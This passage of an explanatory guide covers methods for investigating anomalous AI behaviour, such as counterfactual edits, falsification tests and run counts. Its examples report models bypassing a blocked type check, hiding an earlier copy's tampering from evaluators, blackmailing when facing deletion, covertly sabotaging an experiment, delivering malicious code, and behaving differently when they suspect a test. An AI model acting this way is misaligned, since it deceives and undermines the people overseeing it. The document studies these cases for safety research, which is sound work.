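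The replays support only part of the original explanation. Believing that the people were simulated, or failing to consider that they might be real, may have helped start the attack but didn't keep it going. Even the claim about how the attack started needs some caution, because Anthropic's early edit changed the model's own reasoning. A sentence such as "this might harm real people" adds information, but it also draws the model's attention to ethics, and the model may try to stay consistent with it because it appears as the model's own thought. The drop from 83 to 13 percent doesn't separate these effects.

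"Momentum" can't be a property of the transcript alone, because the institute gave other models the same history and Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. If momentum is the right word, it means some models' tendency to persist with a plan they find under way. Mythos 5 could persist through motivated reasoning, so the two accounts are compatible.

Both organisations relied on simulated replays and used language models to classify the results. Anthropic warns that the replays may not match the original environment. It also notes that the other models had to continue a history they hadn't written. They might have behaved differently with a history of their own.

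### Why newer models behaved better

Both reports found that newer Anthropic models attacked far less. In Anthropic's replays, newer models such as Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 started the attack in at most 13 percent of runs. The institute also built 100 new simulated scenarios and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 1 percent, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent and Opus 5.5 in none.

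XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved alignment training may have contributed. The models' stated reasons support this. When Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 did not attack in the institute's scenarios, the reason given in their chains of thought was mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. When Mythos 5 did not attack, it was mostly because of practical obstacles, which suggests that it would have attacked even more often if attacking had been easier.

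The institute thinks the newer models may have behaved well because they recognised that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2 percent of its chains of thought, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. In the replays of the original incident, models that suspected such a test generally didn't attack. The institute says only that its data can't rule out this explanation for the improvement.

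The newer models' stated reasons aren't conclusive, because a model that suspects an alignment test has good reason to write that an attack would be out of scope. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 what the evaluation was for, 45 percent of its answers mentioned alignment, compared with 2 percent of its chains of thought. The model may have had suspicions that it didn't write down, or the question may have prompted them.

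Some further experiments would give different results under the two readings:

| Experiment | If training explains the improvement | If awareness explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a newer model's runs with and without signs that it suspects a test | Attacks are rare in both | Attacks are more common in runs without suspicion |
| Remove the cues by which a newer model recognises the test | Attacks stay rare | Attacks increase as suspicion falls |
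| Tell Mythos 5 that the run is a test of its alignment | Attacks remain common | Attacks become rare |

The first comparison needs only existing transcripts, but it could miss a real difference if models suspect a test without saying so. Singh and colleagues made this comparison for the funding email and found that Kimi behaved almost identically whether or not it remarked that it might be in a test. They distinguish between noticing that a situation is artificial and working out what the test measures, and only the latter tells a model how to pass. The second experiment is the most informative if the researchers confirm that suspicion fell. The third can show that awareness is enough to make Mythos 5 behave well, but not that awareness is why the newer models behave well. Anthropic could also compare versions of one model from before and after alignment training, but the institute would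 need access to them to do the same. Both causes may well have contributed, in which case the useful result is the size of each effect.

### How to use a stated reason

A model's stated reason belongs on the list of candidate explanations, with a note of its source and what the researcher asked. For example, "the model attacked because it believed the people were simulated" is a candidate explanation. It differs from the observation that the model wrote in its chain of thought that the people were simulated, which remains true even if the explanation is wrong.

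The researcher should then ask about the act in both the first and the third person, several times each, in separate sessions, changing only the pronouns. A fresh copy of the model should see the complete transcript but no hint that the work is its own. If the answers differ, the researcher needs to explain why, and should be more suspicious of the more flattering one. Agreement doesn't confirm the explanation, because both answers come from models with the same training and the same general ideas about what causes such behaviour.

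Researchers can test a model's stated reason as they would anyone else's guess. Suppose a coding model leaves the tests failing and its chain of thought states that they were already broken. The researcher can repair the tests and run the model again. If it still leaves them failing just as often, the broken tests didn't cause the behavior, though the model may have used them as an excuse.

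## Choosing tests that could prove an explanation wrong

An investigator model that suggests an explanation can usually suggest a test of it too, but the explanation would often pass that test even if it were false. Suppose a new version of a chatbot refuses more harmless requests, and the investigator model suggests that this is because it now refuses questions about medicines. As a test, the investigator model proposes sending twenty more questions about medicines, and the chatbot refuses most of them. It would have refused the same questions if it had become more likely to refuse any question about health, or any request for advice. Questions about exercise or tax would distinguish between these explanations, but someone looking only for examples that fit the original one has no reason to ask them.

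*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Language models show it in experiments, so a researcher shouldn't let an investigator model choose the tests without guidance.

### The 2-4-6 task

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known experiment on this in 1960. He told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples, telling them each time whether the triple fit. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fits. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so every triple that fits this guess also fits the rule, and the mistake only shows when they try a triple that breaks their guess, such as 1, 2, 3. Only 6 of the 29 were right the first time they announced a rule, though 21 found it eventually.

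Participants wrote down their reason for each triple they tested, so Wason could tell whether it fit their current guess. The ratio of triples that didn't fit to triples that did averaged 1.79 among people whose first answer was right and 0.24 among the rest.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a similar task with 16 different rules. The model first sees a triple that fits several rules. For example, 79, 43 and 31 are all prime, all positive and in descending order. On each of up to 45 turns, the model then guesses the rule, proposes a new triple and learns whether it fits. A game counts as a success if the model states the right rule at any point, even if it later guesses a different one.

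The experiment tested eight models in eleven set-ups, because three sizes of Qwen3 took part both with and without a chain of thought. Without special instructions, success rates ranged from 6 percent for the smallest Qwen3 to 73 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached 78 percent with extra instructions. In every set-up, the model proposed more compatible than incompatible tests. Models tended to solve more games in set-ups where they proposed a larger share of incompatible tests.

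That correlation doesn't mean critical testing accounts for all of the differences. Turning on chain of thought raised the three Qwen3 models' success by 8 to 15 percentage points, yet their ratios of incompatible to compatible tests fell. The models were probably making better guesses, which compensated for testing them less critically.

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people:

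- *Think-in-Opposites* tells the model to pick one feature of an example, imagine a triple that is opposite in that respect, and test whether it still fits. It also tells the model to "test triples that both confirm and contradict your current idea".
- *Dual-Goal* asks for two rules instead of one. Triples that fit the hidden rule are called DAX and all others MED, and the model has to describe both groups. A triple outside its guess is then an example of something it is looking for, instead of a failure.

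Jhaveri and colleagues report that such instructions raised average success from 42 to 56 percent. Those figures match the averages for the six set-ups that used a chain of thought. In the other five set-ups, Think-in-Opposites raised the average from 19 to 25 percent, but Dual-Goal lowered it to 13 percent. Think-in-Opposites also helped on a different puzzle, in which models worked out which objects switch on a machine. All five models that reasoned before answering improved, by 2 to 29 points.

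Think-in-Opposites is easy to adapt to an anomaly. The researcher can ask the investigator model to name one feature that the refused requests share, write otherwise similar requests that lack it, and predict whether the chatbot will refuse them.

### When a confirming test can refute

In 1987, the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued that testing examples that fit a guess isn't always a mistake. It fails in Wason's task because the true rule is broader than most people's guesses. When the true rule is narrower than the guess, only an example that fits the guess can refute it. The table applies this to the guess that the chatbot refuses questions about medicines.

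| The guess is... | What the chatbot really refuses | A test that would refute the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | All questions about health | Ask about exercise; it refuses |
| Too broad | Only questions about doses of medicines | Ask how a medicine was discovered; it answers |
| Partly right | Questions about doses, of medicines or pesticides | Either ask how a medicine was discovered or ask about a dose of pesticide |

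The researcher doesn't know which row applies, so the tests should include both cases the guess covers and cases it doesn't. Counting an investigator model's confirming tests is therefore a poor way to measure its judgement unless one also knows how its guesses relate to the truth.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) used games designed so that the first guess at a rule would usually be too narrow, then checked how each later guess related to the true rule. The rules concern the meanings of words instead of numbers. For example, a model might see "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", which are all vertebrates, when the rule is that all three things are animals. The model has 20 turns to find the rule by proposing other triples. Twelve models played 100 games each. In almost all of them, the guess was too narrow on more than half of the turns, so only a triple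 that didn't fit the guess could have refuted it.

Instruction-tuned models, which answer without a long chain of thought, made confirming tests 66 to 82 percent of the time and found the rule in 33 to 41 percent of games. The larger reasoning models generally did better. GPT-5.2-Chat, the best of them, made confirming tests 27 percent of the time and found the rule in 75 percent of games. Small reasoning models did worse than any of the instruction-tuned ones, and GPT-5-Nano found the rule in 12 percent of games.

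Stronger models also failed in a different way. GPT-5.2-Chat's guesses only partly overlapped with the rule on a larger share of turns in failed games than in successful ones, a difference of 27 percentage points. In 92 percent of its failed games, it proposed a rule about spelling at least once, such as all the words starting with the same letter. GLM-5 and GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern, but GPT-5-Nano's spelling guesses were not significantly more common in failures. A strong model that fails may therefore need better candidate explanations more than better tests.

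### Results on newer models

Neither experiment included the models researchers would use today, and simple rule-finding may no longer challenge the best ones. In a 2026 benchmark by Hugging Face based on the card game Eleusis, GPT-5.2 Pro eventually found the hidden rule in 97 percent of rounds. The benchmark didn't measure whether models favoured confirming tests, but it compared their confidence with their accuracy. Although GPT-5.2 Pro was much better calibrated, other models that reported 80 percent confidence in a rule were often right only about 20 percent of the time, so an investigator model's confidence is a poor reason to stop testing.

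Current models still have trouble in more realistic investigations. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) has 52 tasks made from the records of real laboratories. In most of them, a model designs its own experiments, and a second model returns results from the laboratory's data or from programs fitted to that data. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 45.0 out of 100 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 40.2. A run gets zero if it misses any essential point, but an expert's route through the same tasks still averaged 97.8.

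Wan and Zhu traced 16 runs in which Opus 5.5 scored zero on tasks that required experiments. Twelve failed because of a decision about experiments, and in seven of these the model had accepted a mechanism without testing it. In one task, a test for sugar in oysters gave readings about 30 percent too low. Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out, but it never tested the transfer of one microlitre of sample, which delivered only about 70 percent of the intended amount. Doubling the budget rescued only two of the eight failed runs that had nearly used up their original budget.

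### Writing down what each rival predicts

Before running a test, a researcher can write down how likely its result would be under each explanation, which helps avoid tests that every explanation would pass. For example, the new version of the coding model leaves the tests failing in 60 of 200 runs, up from 24. Suppose there are three possible explanations: the testing tool may time out before slow programs finish (50 percent likely), the model may run out of tokens (30 percent), or the model may stop early, treating the task as finished (20 percent).

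The investigator model proposes running the new version on similar tasks to see whether the failure rate stays high. The researcher considers tripling the testing tool's time limit instead, to see whether the failure rate falls by at least half. After either result, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each explanation:

P(explanation | result) = P(explanation) × P(result | explanation) / P(result),

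where P(result) is the sum of P(explanation) × P(result | explanation) over all three.

| Explanation | Before | Probability that failures stay high | If they do | Probability that failures halve | If they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing tool times out | 50% | 0.9 | 53% | 0.9 | 80% |
| Model runs out of tokens | 30% | 0.8 | 28% | 0.3 | 16% |
| Model stops early | 20% | 0.8 | 19% | 0.1 | 4% |

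The result with the longer limit raises the probability of the timeout explanation from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.45 + 0.09 + 0.02) = 0.80. Running more of the same tasks barely changes the probabilities, because failures are likely to stay high under all three explanations. Someone who looked only at the 0.9 in the first row would think both tests supported the timeout explanation equally well.

Testing with the longer limit could also count against the timeout explanation, which is currently the most likely. If failures don't halve, its probability drops from 50 to 11 percent, while that of running out of tokens rises to 48 percent and that of stopping early to 41 percent. These figures assume that the true cause is one of the three, and an unlisted cause could change them considerably.

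*Expected information gain* combines the possible results of a test into one number. It is the average amount by which the test reduces uncertainty, measured as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

expected gain = H before − Σ P(result) × H after that result.

Running more tasks has an expected information gain of about 0.014 bits, compared with 0.40 bits for changing the time limit. The probabilities behind these figures are rough judgements, but the gap is so large that moderate errors in them wouldn't change which test to choose.

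An investigator model that writes these predictions won't necessarily choose a better test. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) gave ten models five experiments to work out which of 20 mechanisms governed a simulated chemical reaction. After each experiment, software reported how well every mechanism fit the data. Even the weaker models usually identified the plausible rivals, but they were less reliable at predicting how the rivals would differ and probably also at choosing experiments to tell them apart.

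Two responses about the same chemical reaction listed the same rival mechanisms but proposed different tests. The first proposed starting with very little of the raw material, because the reaction would then slow down or stall under one mechanism but keep going under two others. The second proposed adding some of the finished product, which had little to do with the difference the test was meant to detect, and predicted only that this might matter under one mechanism.

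Kuroki and colleagues then told nine models to compare the rival explanations, design an experiment to separate them and predict its results. The written predictions improved on average for all nine, according to judge models. But accuracy changed by −5.5 to +4.5 points, and no change was clearly different from zero. The most accurate method was a program that simulated every mechanism and picked the experiment with the highest approximate information gain.

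*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes a system that divides the work similarly. The language model only proposes candidate structures and does not choose the experiments. Researchers rarely have a simulator for a language model's behaviour, but they can still ask the investigator model for candidate explanations and possible tests, assign the probabilities themselves and use a spreadsheet to rank the tests.

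### POPPER

One test rarely settles a question, but every further test raises the risk of a false positive. Huang and colleagues designed POPPER to deal with this problem, and it kept false confirmations close to its 10 percent limit on shuffled data. They named it after Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that scientists should try to refute their theories rather than confirm them.

POPPER starts from a hypothesis such as "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", an immune-system protein. It then repeats four steps:

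1. A language model derives something measurable that should be absent if the hypothesis is false, such as a correlation between the gene's activity and that of related genes. It sees the names of the available data columns but not the data, so it can't choose a test by looking at the result.
2. Another model checks that the test is relevant. If the hypothesis could be false and the test still come out positive, POPPER should discard the test.
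3. An agent writes and runs the analysis, which produces a p-value.
4. POPPER converts the p-value into an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that can be multiplied across tests, and updates the running total.

The formula e = κ × p^(κ−1) converts a p-value p into an e-value e, where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With κ = 0.5, which matches the published example, a p-value of 1 gives an e-value of 0.5 and a p-value of 0.0088 gives about 5.3.

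An e-value works like the payout from a fair bet against the *null hypothesis*, which here is that the gene has no such effect. If the null is true, someone who starts with one pound and reinvests everything has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching ten pounds. POPPER therefore accepts the hypothesis when the product of the e-values reaches 10 for a tolerated error rate of 10%, or 1/α for a rate of α. It can check the product after every test and stop at any time without exceeding that error rate, which isn't true of ordinary p-values.

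For ZAP70, the first test found nothing and halved the total to 0.5. The second raised it to 2.67. The third produced no result. The fourth had a p-value of 0.00047 and brought the total to 30.78, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

| | Mostly social science and biology | Interleukin-2 genes | Interferon-gamma genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptances, POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| False acceptances, no relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
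| False acceptances, model estimates the evidence itself | 15.2% | 1.6% | 18.0% |
| True hypotheses accepted, POPPER | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |

These results come from Claude Sonnet 3.5, with at most three tests per hypothesis in the first column and five in the others. The arithmetic can't compensate for a model that designs irrelevant tests or miscalculates p-values. With the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5, POPPER wrongly accepted 78 percent of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians who tried the same kind of task had error rates similar to POPPER's but took almost ten times as long. The group was too small to rule out a real difference in accuracy.

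POPPER's main weakness for explaining anomalies is that it tries to refute the null hypothesis, not the favoured explanation. Its false-acceptance rates were measured on shuffled data, so they don't show how often POPPER would accept the wrong explanation for a relationship that does exist. For example, if POPPER tested whether safety training made a chatbot refuse more often, it could gather strong evidence that refusals rose after the training, even if a system prompt change on the same day caused the increase.

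The 10 percent limit also applies to each hypothesis separately, so a researcher testing many candidates needs a correction for the whole set. Like POPPER, DISCO, Madras and colleagues' method for finding patterns in models' behaviour, multiplies e-values, but it adds such a correction. It tests the same claim repeatedly on new outputs, whereas POPPER tests different consequences of a hypothesis. In one version of DISCO, the agent that chooses which claim to test next sees only a rough category for the evidence on each claim, not the studied model's outputs, so it can't tailor claims to those outputs.

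A researcher can adapt the betting idea to compare explanations by treating a rival explanation as the null hypothesis. In the coding example, the probability that failures will halve is 0.9 under the timeout explanation and 0.3 under the token explanation. If failures do halve, the evidence against the token explanation is multiplied by 0.9/0.3 = 3. If they don't, it is multiplied by 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14. If three different tests with these same probabilities all came out as the timeout explanation predicts, the total would reach 27, which is above the threshold of 10.

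This limits false rejections of the token explanation to 10 percent only if the explanation's predicted probabilities are right given earlier results. When Huang and colleagues had a language model estimate such ratios, the false rejection rate exceeded the limit on two of the three benchmarks. The researcher should therefore base the probabilities on measured rates where possible, such as by checking how often runs that hit the token limit had also hit a timeout.

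## Changing one thing and measuring the effect

Most tests that can distinguish between rival explanations of a model's behaviour are counterfactual tests, which compare how often the behaviour occurs with and without its proposed cause. One rerun isn't enough, because a model that breaks a rule in 30 percent of runs will usually follow the rule in the next run even if the researcher's change had no effect.

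Suppose a coding model leaves the tests failing in 30 percent of runs. The investigator model suggests that it stops early because the prompt contains the sentence "Finish as quickly as you can". Testing this takes six steps:

1. *Reproduce the behaviour.* Run the original prompt again with the same model version and settings, and confirm that the rate is still near 30 percent.
2. *Fix how to count it.* Before seeing any new runs, decide what counts as a failure, including awkward cases such as a model that deletes the failing test.
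3. *Edit one feature.* Delete the sentence and leave the rest of the prompt alone.
4. *Resample.* Run the original and edited prompts equally often and in mixed order, so that any change on the provider's side affects both.
5. *Compare the rates*, with a margin of error for the difference.
6. *Run a control edit.* Delete a different sentence of similar length that shouldn't matter, such as one about naming files.

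If failures fall to 12 percent without the sentence about speed and stay near 30 percent after the control edit, the sentence probably matters. If they fall to 12 percent in both cases, any change to the prompt might reduce failures, and the result doesn't specifically support the explanation about speed.

Rare behaviours are hard to reproduce. A behaviour that occurs in 13 percent of runs will almost certainly appear at least once in 30 runs, but one that occurs in 1 percent has a 74 percent chance of not appearing. The software that runs a model can alter its behaviour. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes tests for companies that host Kimi models, because users can't easily tell a defect in the model from a fault in the hosting. All conditions of an experiment should therefore use the same host.

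A control can also test whether a model misunderstood a question. Singh and colleagues gave DeepSeek R1 a maths evaluation along with a note from an earlier copy of itself. In the note, the copy said it had tampered with the questions to prevent the model from being accurately assessed for use in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had seen anything suspicious, R1 answered no in 46.9 percent of runs. It might not have thought the question covered the note. The researchers therefore wrote a version in which the copy had tampered for fun, which gave R1 little reason to hide it. R1 then answered no in only 1 of 86 runs, so it had understood that the question covered the note.

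In another version, a whistleblowing developer had done the tampering instead of a copy of R1, and R1's deception rate fell to 7.4 percent. One possible explanation was that R1 treated its copy's note as more credible, but it expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2 percent for the copy's and 16.6 percent for the developer's). The researchers therefore rejected that explanation and favoured the view that R1 was acting to stay consistent with its earlier self.

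### How many runs a test needs

The number of runs depends mostly on the size of the change the researcher wants to detect. If the behaviour's true rate is p₁ before the edit and p₂ after it, the number of runs needed in each condition is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

With 30 runs per condition and a base rate of 50 percent, a change must be about 33 points to have an 80 percent chance of being statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Detecting a change half that size takes roughly four times as many runs.

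| Change in the rate | Example | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 86% to 18% | Blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 after the removal of one instruction | about 10 |
| 50% to 17% | Illustration | about 30 |
| 65% to 35% | Kimi K2.5's disclosures in the funding email without the ethical content | about 40 |
| 13% to 6.5% | A halving of Kimi K2 Thinking's rate of bypassing the type check | about 325 |
| 50% to 40% | Illustration | about 385 |
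| 65% to 59% | Kimi K2.5's disclosures with the company in Sweden instead of Myanmar | about 1,020 |

The formula is unreliable for very small samples, so the first row comes from an exact calculation.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) treat 20 runs per model as enough to show that a behaviour recurs but too few to rank the models. They ran 12 models 20 times each in a fictional AI laboratory whose research agent had objected to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs, for example by writing zeros over a file the training program needed. The 95 percent confidence interval for that rate is wide, from about 34 to 74 percent. A model that never sabotaged the experiment in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 16 percent.

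### Why Kimi bypassed the type check

The investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which bypassed a blocked commit in 13 percent of runs, shows how several tests can build on one another. Kimi's task was to improve a software library's type checking, which detects code that uses the wrong kind of data. Kimi had just added the check that blocked the commit, and Kimi could follow its instructions only by fixing all the old type errors.

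*If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that the investigators asked whether the bypass was intentional or a mistake and, if it was intentional, whether Kimi knew that the developer would disapprove.

On the first question, Kimi's third-person answers were evidence against a misunderstanding, and the gradual fall in bypasses as errors became fewer supported laziness. Comparing many errors with none would have been less informative, because with no errors nothing blocks the commit, so bypasses would disappear whatever their cause.

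Fewer errors make a task less tedious, but they also leave fewer chances to get stuck, so the decline could partly reflect ability. Another test could compare a library with hundreds of trivial errors to one with a few very difficult errors. A lazy model would be expected to bypass more often in the first library, and a model that lacked the ability would be expected to do so more often in the second. *Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind the essay, concludes that Kimi has a real tendency to choose options that take less effort. There was no independent record of why the model acted, so this conclusion relies on agreement between separate experiments.

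To answer the second question, the investigators gave Kimi a chance to hide what it had done. They let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the bypass, and a broad one, which would catch it. If Kimi knew it had done something wrong, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after bypassing the check than after fixing every error, but the investigators never saw this.

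They call this result inconclusive because Kimi could have known that the developer would disapprove and still not have chosen the narrow review. It may have recognised the choice as a test, failed to realise that a narrow review would hide the bypass, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to cover it up. Also, 100 runs would contain only about 13 bypasses. Even if Kimi chose the broad review after all 13, its true rate of choosing the narrow one could be as high as 21 percent.

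The essay advises researchers to change their minds very little when a prediction fails, unless they have good reason to think the experiment would have worked if the explanation were true. That is sensible when a test is badly built, but researchers could also use it to dismiss every result that contradicts a favourite explanation. A *positive control* reduces this risk. Before testing Kimi, the researcher could instruct a model to bypass the check and conceal the bypass, then see whether it chooses the narrow review. If it does, the test can detect concealment, and a negative result for Kimi deserves more weight.

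### The blackmail instruction

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, models in fictional scenarios blackmailed people and committed other harmful acts when they had no other way to achieve their goals. Nobody had told them to, and when a model faced deletion, the blackmail looked like self-preservation.

Hopman and colleagues examined a prompt that told the model to consider "what that situation implies for your ability to continue pursuing your goals". *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that removing this instruction cut Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86 to 18 percent. A drop this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the original rate is a poor guide to how the model would behave without the instruction.

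The edit leaves the motive for the blackmail unclear. The instruction makes the model reflect on its situation, but it also suggests that the model has goals worth protecting, so it may have caused the blackmail by prompting self-preservation. Researchers could separate these effects by keeping the request to analyse the situation and deleting only the part about goals. In a different kind of test, Macar and colleagues found that sentences expressing self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate, which is some evidence against that motive. Neither experiment explains the remaining 18 percent.

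### Edits that change too much or too little

An edit can remove less than the researcher intended. To take the ethical content out of the funding email's documents, Singh and colleagues replaced surveillance of people with surveillance of vehicles. They then checked what Kimi K2.5 wrote when it had to justify its changes to the email. Its justifications no longer mentioned human rights, but 26 percent still cited an ethical concern, down from 84 percent. The drop in disclosures from 65 to 35 percent may therefore understate how much ethical concerns affect disclosure.

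Edits with the same purpose can also have different effects. In a related scenario, a company's drones helped a government relocate people to make way for infrastructure. Kimi disclosed this in 62 percent of runs. The researchers then added a legal assessment to the documents to make the operations look lawful. When the assessment cited specific laws, disclosures fell to 46 percent, but when it only stated that everything was lawful, they fell to 33 percent. The researchers couldn't fully explain the difference.

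Testing one feature at a time can miss a cause when other causes are enough to produce the same result. Changing the company's location in the funding email from Myanmar to Sweden made no clear difference at first, with disclosures at 65 percent for Myanmar and 59 percent for Sweden. Stronger reasons to disclose were hiding the effect of the country. After the researchers removed several of them, including signs that the email was misleading, the same change cut disclosures from 19 to 3 percent.

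A *factorial design* deals with this problem by testing features in combination. *AM-Bench* (2026) varied whether a model faced a threat and whether it had an opportunity to misbehave. Misbehaviour was usually most common when both were present and close to zero when neither was. For GPT-5.4 mini and nano, however, the opportunity alone sometimes produced at least as much misbehaviour as both together. A researcher who removed only the threat when testing those models might wrongly conclude that nothing in the scenario mattered.

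The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features, so researchers can switch each feature on or off at random instead of testing every combination equally often. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* describes a study that did this with 12 features in 11 scenarios, covering 23 models and more than 600,000 runs. Giving a model explicit goals, or implying that the people in the scenario had different goals from its own, raised the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of about 1.5. Even with this many runs, the study didn't establish why. A conflict of goals might make a model act against people for its own ends, or might just draw its attention to the opportunity. For a single anomaly, it's more practical to test the few most plausible causes separately and together.

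### Models that notice the test

An edit can change the behaviour by making a scenario look more or less like a test. Singh and colleagues dropped runs in which Kimi's output mentioned that it might be in a test. These made up less than 10 percent of runs throughout. If an edit affects which runs are dropped, for example by making the model more likely to treat the scenario as a test, the remaining runs in the two conditions are no longer comparable, so it's better to report the result both with and without the dropped runs.

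Splitting runs by whether the model voiced suspicion is often too imprecise to help. In the sabotage experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. It sabotaged the experiment covertly in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. These figures are consistent with anything from a large effect to none.

Researchers can also directly manipulate a model's awareness that it is being evaluated. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of safety research, reports an Anthropic experiment on a blackmail scenario in which a Claude model hadn't blackmailed anyone. The researchers suppressed patterns in the network associated with recognising evaluations. The model then voiced suspicion of being evaluated in 3 percent of runs instead of 71, and it resorted to blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Suppressing those patterns may have affected other parts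 of the model's thinking, but the result is a reason not to take a rate of zero at face value. Suspicion can also increase misbehaviour. According to the same digest, Gemini models sometimes behaved worse when they suspected an evaluation, because they reasoned that simulated actions had no consequences.

### Incidents that nobody can rebuild

A researcher who wants to rerun an incident needs the complete transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time. Companies that don't save both may be unable to run a counterfactual test. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites the randomness in a model's decisions as another basic limit on reconstructing what an agent did. The researcher can estimate how often the model takes a certain action from a given starting point, but can't recover the sequence of random outcomes that led to the incident.

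Live websites and other people's replies are harder to restore. A language model can make up plausible results for the studied model's actions, as in the replays of the July 2026 incident. Google DeepMind's auditing method, Gram, uses an agent to turn audit runs into fixed environments with scripted replies, which keeps conditions the same across runs. But an edit may lead the studied model to do something the script doesn't cover, and a mismatched reply could then confuse it or reveal that the environment is fake.

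### Counting errors

Margins of error like those of Lynch and colleagues cover variation between runs but not mistakes by the judge model. Suppose a judge correctly recognises 90 percent of the runs with a behaviour and 90 percent of those without it. A true fall from 65 to 35 percent will be measured as a fall from 62 to 38 percent, which understates the effect by six percentage points. If the judge makes mistakes at different rates in the two conditions, it can also create a difference where none exists. This could easily happen if an edit removes words that the judge uses as clues.

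Checking a judge against a person takes little time. For *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person reviewed ten transcripts for each of three judge models without seeing the judge's verdicts or the name of the studied model. The transcripts were chosen to include borderline cases. Two judges agreed with the reviewer on every case the reviewer could decide, but the third agreed on only 7 of 10. Ten cases are enough to reveal a poor judge, but too few to show that a judge is highly accurate.

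Researchers can check a grading program by giving it answers they know are wrong. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a set of software tests that caught 15 of 16 deliberately broken programs. The tests missed a program that rearranged a list it should have left alone, because the only relevant test used a list that was already in order. With any grading method, the person or model counting the results shouldn't know which condition a run came from. These checks are more important when systems such as CHIVE automate counterfactual tests, because nobody may read the individual runs.

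### When the cause lies in training

Editing a prompt can show what triggers a behaviour, but not why training produced a model that responds this way. To find that out, researchers need to change the training or compare versions of the model saved at different stages of training.

| What changes | What the comparison can show | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The random seed, which sets details such as the order of the data | Whether the anomaly recurs or was a fluke of one training run | A new training run for each seed |
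| The checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training | When the behaviour appeared | Little, if the developer saved checkpoints |
| The training data or the rewards | Whether the suspected part contributed to the behaviour | At least one repeat of the affected stage |

Sample size is a bigger problem here because each training run is only one observation, however many answers the researcher collects from the resulting model. If five runs with new seeds all fail to reproduce an anomaly, it could still occur in up to 45 percent of runs.

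Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) uses checkpoints and retraining to study the open model OLMo 2 7B. The model complied with some harmful requests when they included a formatting instruction. For example, it refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied when the request limited the message to 50 words or fewer. The researchers compared checkpoints from before and after a stage of *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as accepted and one as rejected. Harmful compliance rose sharply during this stage, so they looked for the cause in its 378,000 pairs.

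They ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between the two answers resembled the change in the model's behaviour, as measured by its internal activations. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The researchers then repeated the training stage with different changes to the data:

- *Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs* reduced harmful responses by 63 percent.
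- *Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on top-ranked pairs* reduced them by 78 percent, with a small loss in mathematical ability.
- *Removing all the data written by four of the 20 models that had generated it* reduced them by 84 percent.

The baseline was a repeat of the stage on unmodified data, and the control edit removed equal numbers of pairs at random. The edit that most reduced harmful responses isn't necessarily the best evidence about their cause. Removing everything that four models wrote changes many features of the data at once. Swapping labels keeps all the text and changes only which answer the training favours, but it also trains the model to refuse, which could reduce harmful responses whatever had caused them. Removing the suspected pairs is the most direct test of whether they contributed, and the harmful responses that remained must have some other source.

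### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company traced an odd habit in its models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 percent more often, usually in metaphors, and "gremlin" 52 percent more often. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found it concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". This personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere.

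The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language, so it could account for some of these mentions of goblins. To find out whether training had also contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to compare outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same training tasks that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to favour the outputs with those words in 76.2 percent of the datasets examined.

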